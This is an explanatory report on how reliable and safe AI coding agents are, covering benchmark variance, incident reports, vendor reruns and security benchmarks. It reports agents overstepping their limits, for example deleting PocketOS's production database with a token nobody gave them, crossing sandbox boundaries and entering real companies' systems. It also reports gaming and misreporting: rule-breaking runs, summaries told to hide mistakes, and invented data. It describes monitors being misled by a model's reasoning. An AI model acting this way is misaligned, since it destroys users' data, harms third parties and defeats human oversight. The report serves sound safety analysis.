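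Liu and colleagues ran three models twice each at temperature 0 on the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark than SWE-bench Verified. The outcome changed between runs on 16% of tasks for DeepSeek-V3, 20% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12% for MiniMax M2.5.

*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development agents, found flips on 11.5% of 980 tasks with one model and 12.7% of 820 with another, again at temperature 0. The success rate on a single project can vary widely between runs, and on one project it fell from 60% in one run to 25% in the next.

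*AgentLens* (2026) shows the starkest contrast between a stable overall score and unstable individual results. It ran the open model GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 scenarios. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. The quality score also includes ratings of the agent's work, so a change between pass and fail moves it only partway. *AgentLens* deliberately used a mid-range model to expose this kind of variation, so a stronger agent would probably have mixed results on fewer than half of the scenarios.

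Overall results for widely used coding agents are fairly steady across repeated runs. *SWE-NFI* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) asked Codex and Claude Code to tidy existing code without changing what it did, and repeated all 188 tasks five times. Codex's average improvement score stayed between 12.4 and 13.4. The share of its valid outputs that passed the checks for unchanged behaviour varied more, from 62.7% to 68.6%. The improvement score counts only code that passed those checks, so most of the variation would not have been visible from that score alone.

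*EvoWeb* (2026) repeated a full web application benchmark three times with newer models. Claude Fable 5's grade had a standard deviation of 0.004 on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A table of single results would have ranked the latter two on a difference of 0.001. Three runs give only a rough standard deviation, and the overall grade can be steady even when results on individual applications vary. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) examined individual tasks for an agent that writes data-processing programs. In that study, 78% of tasks ended the same way in every run, while the overall pass rate stayed within 4 points either way.

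### Failures that repeat

On some of the stable tasks, the agent fails every time. Mehta uses the term "silent semantic failure" for a task on which an agent submits a plausible change in all five runs and every change fails the tests. This happened to GPT-5 on 19 of 50 tasks and to Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 7. These tasks accounted for 68% of GPT-5's failed runs, 40% of Claude's, 80% of Llama 4's and 16% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini's share was low partly because it often submitted nothing. GPT-5 finished every run but failed 56% of them, so a company that monitored only whether its agent finished would have missed those failures.

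Mehta argues that the agents misread the task in the same way each time and so wrote the same wrong fix. The evidence is suggestive at best. Claude's five failed changes to a task shared about 41% of their distinct code tokens, compared with 10% for changes to unrelated tasks. But two attempts at the same bug tend to edit the same file and use the same names, whether or not the agent misread the task in the same way. Comparing the failed changes with successful changes to the same task would test the claim better.

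However, the models tended to fail on the same tasks. Every model failed eight of the tasks in every run, and seven tasks produced silent failures in at least three of the four models. Switching models wouldn't have helped much on these tasks. A test that wrongly rejects correct solutions would produce the same pattern, so some of these failures may not be the agents' fault.

Instructions didn't fix the problem either. Asking Claude to explain the bug and its plan before editing left its success rate at about 65%. Making GPT-5 write a failing test first left its rate at about 44%. In another experiment, Mehta fixed the bug before giving the agents the original report. The agents should have changed nothing, but every model edited the correct code in at least 60% of its runs.

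The published counts are enough to roughly separate recurring failures from occasional ones. The last column below gives the share of failed runs that came from tasks the agent failed every time.

| Agent and study | Runs per task | Runs that failed | Failures from tasks that failed every time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small agent, *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* | 8 | 80% | 81% |
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, Bjarnason and colleagues | 5 | 66% | 72% |
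| Devstral 2 with nano-agent, Bjarnason and colleagues | 5 | 37% | 65% |
| GPT-5, Mehta | 5 | 56% | 68% |
| Llama 4, Mehta | 5 | 82% | at least 80% |

In all five cases, most failures were recurring. The column somewhat overstates how often failures recur, because an agent with a 30% chance of solving a task will still fail five times in a row about 17% of the time. *AgentLens* is a clear exception. GLM-5.1 failed only one scenario there in all five runs, so at least three quarters of its failures came from scenarios it sometimes passed.

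The balance between chance failures and persistent ones therefore depends on the tasks as well as the agent. Chance strongly affects results on tasks near the limit of an agent's ability, while retries don't help on tasks well beyond it. The balance may differ for harmful commands and security flaws.

### The computer also affects the result

Some variation comes from the computing environment rather than the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running the same Claude model and scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six settings for memory and processing limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones.

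At the strictest setting, the system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its resource allowance, even for a moment, and infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of tasks to fail. Tripling that allowance cut this to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed because most of the interrupted runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limits then raised the success rate by almost 4 points, though infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points, because the extra memory made new approaches possible. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science libraries, which works on a machine with ample memory but exhausts a smaller one before the agent has written any code.

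The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten runs each. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. Its staff have noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, perhaps because the service responds more slowly when it is busy, but they haven't measured this formally.

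Unlike token draws, hardware stays the same across repeated runs on one machine. Running the agent ten times on a machine with too little memory therefore gives ten results with the same handicap. Averaging them makes the measurement of the agent on that machine more precise, but it doesn't remove the handicap.

### How many runs are enough

Jarmak gives an example of how easily a single run can mislead. With one run of each, one configuration of a coding agent scored 0.054 higher than another on a scale from 0 to 1, and most of the lead came from a single task. After three runs of each, the lead was 0.0035, too small to distinguish from zero, and the difference on that task had vanished.

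The number of runs needed depends on the spread and on the smallest difference worth detecting. Bjarnason and colleagues use the standard formula

`n ≥ 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ]²`

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between two agents. The 1.96 keeps the chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. With σ at 1.5 points, a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the work.

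A run here means one pass through all 500 tasks. Detecting a 1-point gain takes 36 runs of each agent, or 36,000 attempts in total, while detecting a 5-point difference takes only two runs of each. Few companies would pay for the larger experiment, and few need it, because a 1-point gain rarely justifies switching agents.

Comparing the agents task by task also saves effort, because subtracting one agent's score from the other's on each task removes the variation that comes from some tasks being harder than others. Suppose agent A scores 90, 50 and 10 on three tasks, and agent B scores 88, 47 and 9. A is ahead on every task, by 2, 3 and 1 points, but the 2-point difference in their averages looks negligible compared with the wide range of scores.

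A team that cares about one task may need far more repeated runs than a benchmark does, because it has no other tasks to average over. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts late flights. They combined three agents with two models and ran each pairing 52 times. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above one that left on time.

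Scores from identical runs typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the average scores of all six pairings lay within 0.0095 of one another. Retraining a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation came from differences in the code the agents wrote. When two pairings were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

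The same variation can help someone who just wants a good program. Keeping the best of three permitted attempts raised the score by 0.0081, nearly as much as using a larger model (0.0091). But much of the benefit was specific to the year of flight data the agents had worked with. On the following year's flights, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code.

Ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's rules, for instance by training on data reserved for evaluation. Anyone who picked the best result without reading the code would therefore have tended to pick a run that broke the rules.

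Rule-breaking at that rate, 3.2%, is also easy to miss. Twenty runs would contain no case of it about half the time. A quick way to judge what a clean record is worth is the rule of three: after n runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. It comes from finding the rate q at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

`(1 - q)^n = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n`

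The approximation is good for large n and slightly too high for small n. Ten runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, and a hundred with a rate of up to about 3%.

The rule applies only to the kind of run that was tested, so a hundred clean runs of "fix the failing login test" don't show whether the agent fails on other requests. Running a hundred different requests once each can reveal such failures, but not whether they were bad luck. It therefore makes sense to try many different requests first and then repeat the ones that fail.

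### Testing something that varies

An ordinary software test gives a program a fixed input and compares the output with a fixed answer. This doesn't suit an agent that can solve the same problem in several acceptable ways. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes several software engineering methods that suit such agents better.

Property-based testing uses many generated inputs to check a rule that every acceptable result must obey. For example, a login page must refuse every combination of name and password that isn't on record, however the agent writes the page. Metamorphic testing changes the input in a way that shouldn't affect the result, then compares the results. If the agent fixes the bug when asked to "fix the failing login test" but not when the developer adds "please", something is wrong, and a tester can tell without having the correct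 code in advance.

Other tests set a requirement for a group of runs. A team might require that at least 95 out of 100 runs repair the login page and that none deletes a record. The first requirement is a reasonable test of ordinary reliability. The second is weaker than it looks, because even if none of the 100 runs deletes a record, the true deletion rate could still be as high as about 3% (by the rule of three, at 95% confidence).

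To replay a failed run, a developer needs a record of the model's outputs and the results its tools returned. Huo and colleagues think current testing tools are poorly equipped for this, and they know of no accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs.

They also want tests to cover the agent's trajectory as well as the result. An agent could empty the users table, refill it with invented records and still pass every login test. A test of the trajectory could fail that run at the first deletion.

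## Incident reports and reruns: agents that deleted data or acted outside their task

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, an AI code editor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

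The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It hit a credential mismatch, roughly, a key or password that didn't fit the system it was meant for. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk that PocketOS rented from the cloud company Railway. Deleting it required an API token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for any request, including deletions.

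The agent then sent a single request to delete the volume, and Railway carried it out in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume turned out to hold both the live data and the backups, so both were deleted.

The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and found that the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He published his account about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

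*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, reports that PocketOS got all its data back. Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of disasters. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Techzine wrote that data from recent months could not be fully recovered, but this matches Crane's early account and was probably out of date.

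The accounts also differ on why the agent deleted the data. Crane says it added a step of its own when something blocked the task. A summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". Crane's version deserves more weight, since he was there and the OECD's summary is AI-generated. Abdelwahab also describes the deletion as an attempt to fix something unrelated. But neither man quotes the original request, so it's hard to judge how clear it was. Clearer wording helps if an agent misreads its task, but it may do little to stop an agent from improvising when it gets stuck.

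The model deleted something nobody had mentioned, using a token it had not been given, on the guess that this would affect only the test system. The way Railway and PocketOS had set up their systems made this guess so damaging. The request would have failed if the token had had narrower permissions. Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, and the same delay on requests from programs would have let Crane undo the mistake. A recent backup stored elsewhere, under his own control, would have limited the loss to a few hours' work.

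Crane says Railway's tokens can't be limited at all. Abdelwahab disagrees and lists narrower types, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

### Other deletions

In September 2026 an agent deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes while repairing software that analyses stock-options data. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent caused the loss while rebuilding a test environment. Some folders in that environment were junctions, Windows links that point to folders elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files.

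Unlike the PocketOS agent, this one was probably right to delete something, since rebuilding an environment usually means clearing out the old one, but it was wrong about where the folders led. The agent's access to the live files made the mistake possible, and the lack of a remote backup made it more serious. The deletion also damaged the project's Git history beyond recovery.

The best-known early case dates from July 2025, when the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with the AI service Replit. Lemkin wrote on X that Replit's agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, and then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. The agent ignored the freeze, but it could reach the live data only because Replit did not yet separate development and live databases, which its chief executive promised to do.

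An agent can also cause harm without deleting anything. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages, because it took the instruction to cover automatic notifications too. The wording was ambiguous, and the agent evidently had permission to switch off alerts it didn't need to touch.

### Why a confession is weak evidence

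After the deletion at PocketOS, Crane asked the agent to explain itself. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken all its rules. Live Science took the headline *I violated every principle I was given* from this reply. Crane presents the reply as the agent's on-the-record admission.

But the model wrote that reply the way it writes everything, by sampling tokens that fit the context. By then the context contained the deletion, a set of rules and a user demanding an explanation. The model was likely to produce an apology that went through the rules one by one, whatever had caused the deletion. It even admitted to breaking a rule against destructive *git* commands (commands to the version-control program), although the deletion wasn't a git command.

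Experiments by Anthropic show how much a model's answers about its own actions depend on the question. Claude Opus 4.7 had acted against a real company's system during a security exercise, and researchers later stopped the transcript at various points to question it. The model said yes 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised to use the system. When researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model admitted every time that it had no authorisation. Claude Mythos 5, questioned about another incident, acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note.

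Anthropic made this mistake itself in July 2026, when it reported that its models seemed to have believed they were in a simulation. It based this on the models repeatedly writing that they were in one. In September it said that it should not have made such strong claims from the models' statements.

Agents may also withhold information from users. OpenAI found that when some copies of GPT-5.6 Sol summarised their work to continue it later, they included instructions to hide mistakes. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that this happened in 2.15% of the summaries OpenAI monitored during that model's training, and in 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. One agent that could not find some historical data proposed inventing plausible figures and telling the user only if asked.

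Investigators can still check parts of an agent's confession. The PocketOS agent wrote that it hadn't read Railway's documentation, and its trajectory would show whether that was true. The trajectory is much less useful for working out why the agent didn't read it.

### No count of uneventful runs

A list of incidents can't give an accident rate, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing happened. Agents drafted 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026. If ten of those jobs had ended in a catastrophe, the rate would be one in 11 million. If another 10,000 had ended in small accidents that nobody reported, the overall rate would be about one in 11,000, but the news coverage would be the same. When OpenAI published six incident reports that month, it warned that they were individual cases and not a measure of frequency.

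Published cases are also a biased sample. A developer who restores a deleted folder within five minutes has little reason to report it, so the cases that become public mostly involve missing backups or overly broad permissions. They show which conditions make a deletion serious, but they probably exaggerate the harm a typical deletion causes. They cannot show that agents are more dangerous than people, who also delete live databases by mistake.

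### Running the incidents again

Anthropic had better evidence about its own incidents because it kept the transcripts and could rerun the models. Its September 2026 assessment covers four incidents from security exercises in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems outside the exercise. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

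Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet during such exercises. It found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The fourth incident was in a set of transcripts that this scan had missed. A broader search of about 481 million transcripts, most of them from different kinds of work, found no others as severe.

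Anthropic then simulated the circumstances. In one simulation, the model got a security exercise that it could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. In 82% of 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system. Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. A second set of scenarios used ordinary software, data and operations tasks that the agent couldn't finish without testing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in.

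| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary in other coding work |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The gap between 82% and about a third is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 31% and 33% is not meaningful. The models also rank differently in the two columns. Sonnet 4.6 was the worst at staying in its sandbox but did better than most in the security exercise, so a single "recklessness score" for each model would be misleading.

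These percentages come from tests in which an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, so they don't estimate how often it happens in normal use. Nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear limits. The models took severely harmful actions only when they had described some part of the situation as fake, which was correct in these simulated tests. But Mythos 5 had also called its surroundings simulated in the original incident, when they were real.

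In one run, an unreleased research model broke into a real company's system, recognised the company's name and stopped. In another experiment, Anthropic restarted the model from that point many times and let it take up to ten more actions each time. It backed off in only 5.5% of the reruns.

In the other 94.5%, the model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions and a 90% chance within about 410. But if the same reasoning led it to continue each time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

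### Rates in the system cards

AI companies publish test results for new models in system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff's use of Codex, and Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

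"Half as many" flags doesn't give a rate without the number of flags, and it counts only what the monitor noticed. In the simulation, each model continues from the same recorded session of real work, while a separate model simulates the tools' replies using a snapshot of the project's files. Starting from real work makes the simulation more representative than a test designed to provoke trouble.

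One of OpenAI's tests measures how often a model leaves its assigned target when given a hard or impossible security problem. Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Clears Robot Checks*. By the rule of three, zero observed failures are still consistent with a low failure rate, and OpenAI cautions that seeing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. According to the models' card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newer GPT-6.2 models scored much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those of agents' work.

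*Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Testers started the model in Claude Code from a context they had partly written in advance. It behaved destructively 18% to 25% of the time, compared with 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case. Yet Anthropic's monitoring found that Mythos Preview circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs.

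The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they measure different behaviour and a run contains many outputs. Even so, a gap of more than a thousandfold suggests that the starting situation matters a great deal. The tests are designed to find situations that go wrong, and most monitored work never comes close to one.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about how they would be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, even though one might expect models to behave better when they know they are being watched. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often they would fail.

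### Bad luck or a steady tendency?

The deletion at PocketOS could have been a rare bad draw, or the result of a steady tendency that few tasks bring out.

Anthropic's experiments mostly favour a tendency. The incident with Opus 4.7 comprised four separate runs of the same exercise, and in all four the model mistook the same real company for its fictional target. Four independent slips of that kind would be a strange coincidence. (Anthropic doesn't say how many other runs of the exercise went well.)

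Opus 4.7 made a fairly predictable error about what it was permitted to do. When researchers restarted the model from key moments, it acted against the real company in about 69% of reruns. Adding evidence that the company was real left the rate at 67%, because the model had already identified it as real. A notice in the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model read without changing anything. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

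Mythos 5 showed a stronger blind spot. Separate copies of the model, shown the tool results from its incident one at a time, judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such signs in about 1% of its actions. It could read the evidence correctly in isolation, but rarely did so after a long session of assuming that everything was simulated. This is a severe case of an early guess staying in the context and shaping later steps.

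Chance still mattered at individual steps. When rerun from just before it committed to its harmful plan, Mythos 5 went ahead about 45% of the time. The research model's decision to stop was luck. The situation set the odds, which were sometimes very bad, and sampling determined the outcome of each run.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported more unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some of them run by government agencies. It attributed most of these actions to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages, used the Philadelphia site to send police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic took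 more than two months to notice it. Anthropic said that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", as quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

The false tip doesn't look like persistence, since nothing had blocked the model. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* explains that the model's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms. The PocketOS incident looks more like persistence, because a credential problem blocked the agent and it found a way around. This resemblance is suggestive, but it is much weaker evidence than a rerun would be. A proper test would rebuild the staging environment with a harmless imitation of Railway, give the agent the same request and files, and run it a hundred times.

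Without such tests, the share of reported disasters that were bad luck has to be estimated, and the estimate depends on how safe ordinary situations are. Suppose agents face 1,000 situations once each. Ten are traps with a 50% chance of disaster, and the other 990 each have a 1 in 10,000 chance. The traps would cause about five disasters and the others about 0.1, so nearly every reported disaster would be easy to reproduce. If the chance in ordinary situations were 1% instead, they would cause about ten disasters, and most reports would describe bad luck. The very low rates found in monitoring make the first case more plausible for current models, at least for serious misbehaviour.

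If much of the problem is a tendency, training can reduce it. Anthropic trains models on deliberately impossible tasks and rewards them only for accepting failure. It dropped early versions of these tasks from Mythos 5's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now calls dropping them a mistake. A version of the model trained on a wider range of such tasks showed less of the biased reasoning that Anthropic found in the incident.

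### What limits the damage

Written instructions are the easiest protection to add, but they are unreliable. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 near its harmful actions with a reminder to touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in the context. That figure fell to 55% when the reminder was followed by one turn of the model's own work, and to 40% after three turns. A rule at the top of a project file may be hundreds of turns back by the time it matters. Crane had such rules, and he concludes that the limits must be enforced by the systems an agent connects to.

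Giving the agent a way to stop helps. Anthropic told the research model that it could end the exercise without penalty if a fault had made the exercise impossible. In every rerun, the model then gave up within four turns of losing its original target. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run and also went on to enter someone else's system. A developer can add a line such as "if the credentials don't work, stop and tell me" to any request.

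**Permissions** limit the damage an agent can do however likely it is to make a mistake, because it can't delete a database with a token that doesn't allow deletion. But PocketOS's agent used a token that nobody had given it, and OpenAI's auditing has caught models using other people's credentials to complete tasks. So a narrow token isn't enough if the agent can read a file that contains a broad one. Abdelwahab recommends a connection to Railway that uses short-lived tokens, leaves none on disk and offers only a fixed set of tools. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing, so he goes too far in saying that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

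**Isolation** means running the agent somewhere that has no route to anything valuable. It would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, but the people running the exercises thought they already had it. The links in the test folder on Windows were a smaller version of the same problem. Trying to open a website or a live file from inside the agent's environment before giving it work is therefore a worthwhile test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a second layer for its internal tests, a program that watches for escape attempts or unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. After the later cases, Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

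**Backups** matter most for actions that the agent can't reverse. They need to be stored where the agent's credentials don't give it access, because a copy on the same disk is lost with the original. A nightly backup limits the loss to about a day of data, but PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old. A delay before deletion becomes final also makes recovery possible, with less effort. After the PocketOS case, Railway began applying its 48-hour delay to deletion requests from programs as well. Neither measure can undo a message that an agent has already sent, such as one to the police.

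**Approval prompts** can stop a bad command whatever caused it, but only if the person reads and understands the prompt. Suppose a developer sees 200 prompts a day and one command in 10,000 is destructive. On average, the first destructive command will appear after about 50 working days, and by then the developer will very likely be clicking "approve" out of habit. The temptation is the same as with Karpathy's "Accept All", which referred to edits.

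A careful reader might also have missed the danger at PocketOS, because the request identified the volume by a string of letters and digits and didn't show that it held live data. Crane suggests making a person type the volume's name before deletion, in a step that an agent can't complete by itself. This seems much better than asking about every command, because it would rarely interrupt people and would tell them what they were about to lose. Agents can also misjudge confirmation steps. In one of Anthropic's October cases, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page.

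Software can approve some actions in the user's place. Claude Code's auto mode checks each proposed action that the user hasn't already allowed, and asks the user after three refusals in a row. Anthropic tested it on the transcripts of three incidents. It would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, probably enough to prevent most of the harm, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic thinks the research model's run may have looked too much like a normal security exercise, which the checker had instructions to allow.

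An agent's reasoning can also mislead a separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards. One such monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

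## Benchmarks: how often working generated code is insecure

A login page with a security hole can work normally for years, so the hole is harder to notice than a deleted database. Benchmarks test for such holes by giving models programming tasks and then testing or attacking the code they write. In September 2026 the best agent on one demanding benchmark wrote working code for 87% of the tasks, and more than half of that code failed the security tests. The tasks are features that people had also written insecurely at first, so the failure rate for everyday programming is probably much lower.

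### From task to attack

Researchers at ETH Zurich and other institutions released BaxBench in February 2025. Its 392 tasks require a model to write 28 small web services in each of 14 programming frameworks. The model gets a description of each service. Software then starts the finished program in an isolated container and runs functional tests and a series of attacks on it.

Suppose the service lets users search a folder of files. The tester puts a file containing a random string elsewhere on the machine, then asks the service for a file name such as `../../secret.txt`, in which each `..` means "go up one folder". If the reply contains the random string, the service has returned a file it should have protected. Programmers call this flaw path traversal.

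A failed attack rules out only that attack, so the share of programs found insecure depends heavily on which attacks are tried. *AUTOBAXBUILDER* (von Arx, Mündler et al., 2025) used GPT-5 to write new tests and attacks for BaxBench's 28 services, then ran them on programs that models had already written. The new attacks flagged more than twice as many programs as the original attacks had. The team inspected the 71 new security tests by hand and found only one unsound, so most of the extra flaws were presumably real. The new attacks also missed 164 vulnerable programs that the original ones had caught, mostly because they didn't check for passwords stored as plain text.

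The team used the same method to build AutoBaxBench, a set of 40 new services. The best model there, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, wrote working programs for 83% of the tasks, but only 36% of its programs both worked and withstood the attacks. On BaxBench, those figures were 81% and 60%. More thorough attacks, rather than harder tasks, probably account for much of the drop in the secure score, because the model also scored 36% on the easiest new services, which are simpler than BaxBench's in that each handles only one kind of request. On the ten hardest services, the secure score fell to 25%, although the share of programs that worked was just as high.

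### Features that people first got wrong

BaxBench tasks involve writing small programs from scratch, while coding agents mostly change large existing ones. SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks from Zhao and colleagues, tests this kind of change. The team selected the tasks from about 20,000 records of security repairs. All are in Python, and they cover 79 types of weakness. For each task, the team took the version of the project just before the repair and removed the vulnerable feature. An agent then wrote a request for the feature without mentioning security. The agent under test has to write the feature again. The human-written versions average 175 lines.

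Before accepting a task, the team checked its tests on three versions of the project. The version without the feature had to fail, the vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests but fail the security tests, and the repaired version had to pass both.

One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The agent must write `verify_password()`, which compares a typed password with the site's scrambled copy. The comparison is deliberately slow to hinder attackers who try millions of passwords. SWE-agent, a research scaffold running Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote a version that checked ordinary passwords correctly and passed the functional tests.

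But some accounts have no usable password, and for those the new function returned "no" immediately. Django takes longer to reject a username that doesn't exist, because it does the slow calculation anyway. An attacker could therefore send a list of names, time the replies and learn that some of the accounts exist. The human-written fix runs a decoy calculation so that both cases take about the same time. One of the security tests is named `test_make_password_calls`, so it apparently checks whether the decoy runs rather than measuring the time.

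SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest functional score in the original experiments. It wrote working code for 57% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure for 11.8%, so about 79% of its working solutions were vulnerable. Its instructions included a general reminder to follow good security practice. Features spread over several files were especially difficult. The published rates imply that 20 of its 87 working solutions were secure when the human-written version changed a single file, but only 2 of 19 when it changed more.

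Claude 4 Sonnet was the most capable of the four models in the study, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved far fewer tasks. But on the tasks that all four models solved, Gemini's code was secure 30% of the time and Claude's 18%.

A security test based on an existing repair can also be too strict and reject a different solution that is just as safe. Five software engineers reviewed the tests and judged that 6.5% depended on details of the original repair, and that another 44% might reject some unusual but secure solutions. The team rewrote tests or dropped tasks in response.

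The benchmark contains only features that people had got wrong, so these percentages don't measure how often agents write vulnerable code in ordinary work. If one feature in 50 carried this kind of risk and agents got 80% of those wrong, only 1.6% of all features would be vulnerable for this reason. The benchmark also can't show whether agents are worse than people. A fair comparison would give the same requests to programmers who had never seen the repairs.

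### The leaderboard since April 2026

Endor Labs, which sells security tools to software developers, has extended SusVibes to commercial agents in a leaderboard called the Agent Security League. The leaderboard uses an earlier set of 200 tasks, leaving out those whose security tests require details that nobody could reasonably guess. The published percentages imply that 179 tasks count towards the score. Each agent attempts each task once.

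The April scores below come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026). The scores for Claude Fable 5 with Cursor come from *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026), and the rest come from *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026). The last column is the secure score divided by the functional score.

| Scaffold and model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
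|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 (April) | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 (April) | 62.6% | 22.4% | 36% |
| Cursor, Claude Fable 5 (June) | 72.6% | 29% | 40% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra (September) | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

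Small differences near the top should carry little weight. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) gives Fable 5.1's secure score as 36.9%, one task fewer than 37.4%. Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra is five or six tasks out of 179, based on one attempt per task.

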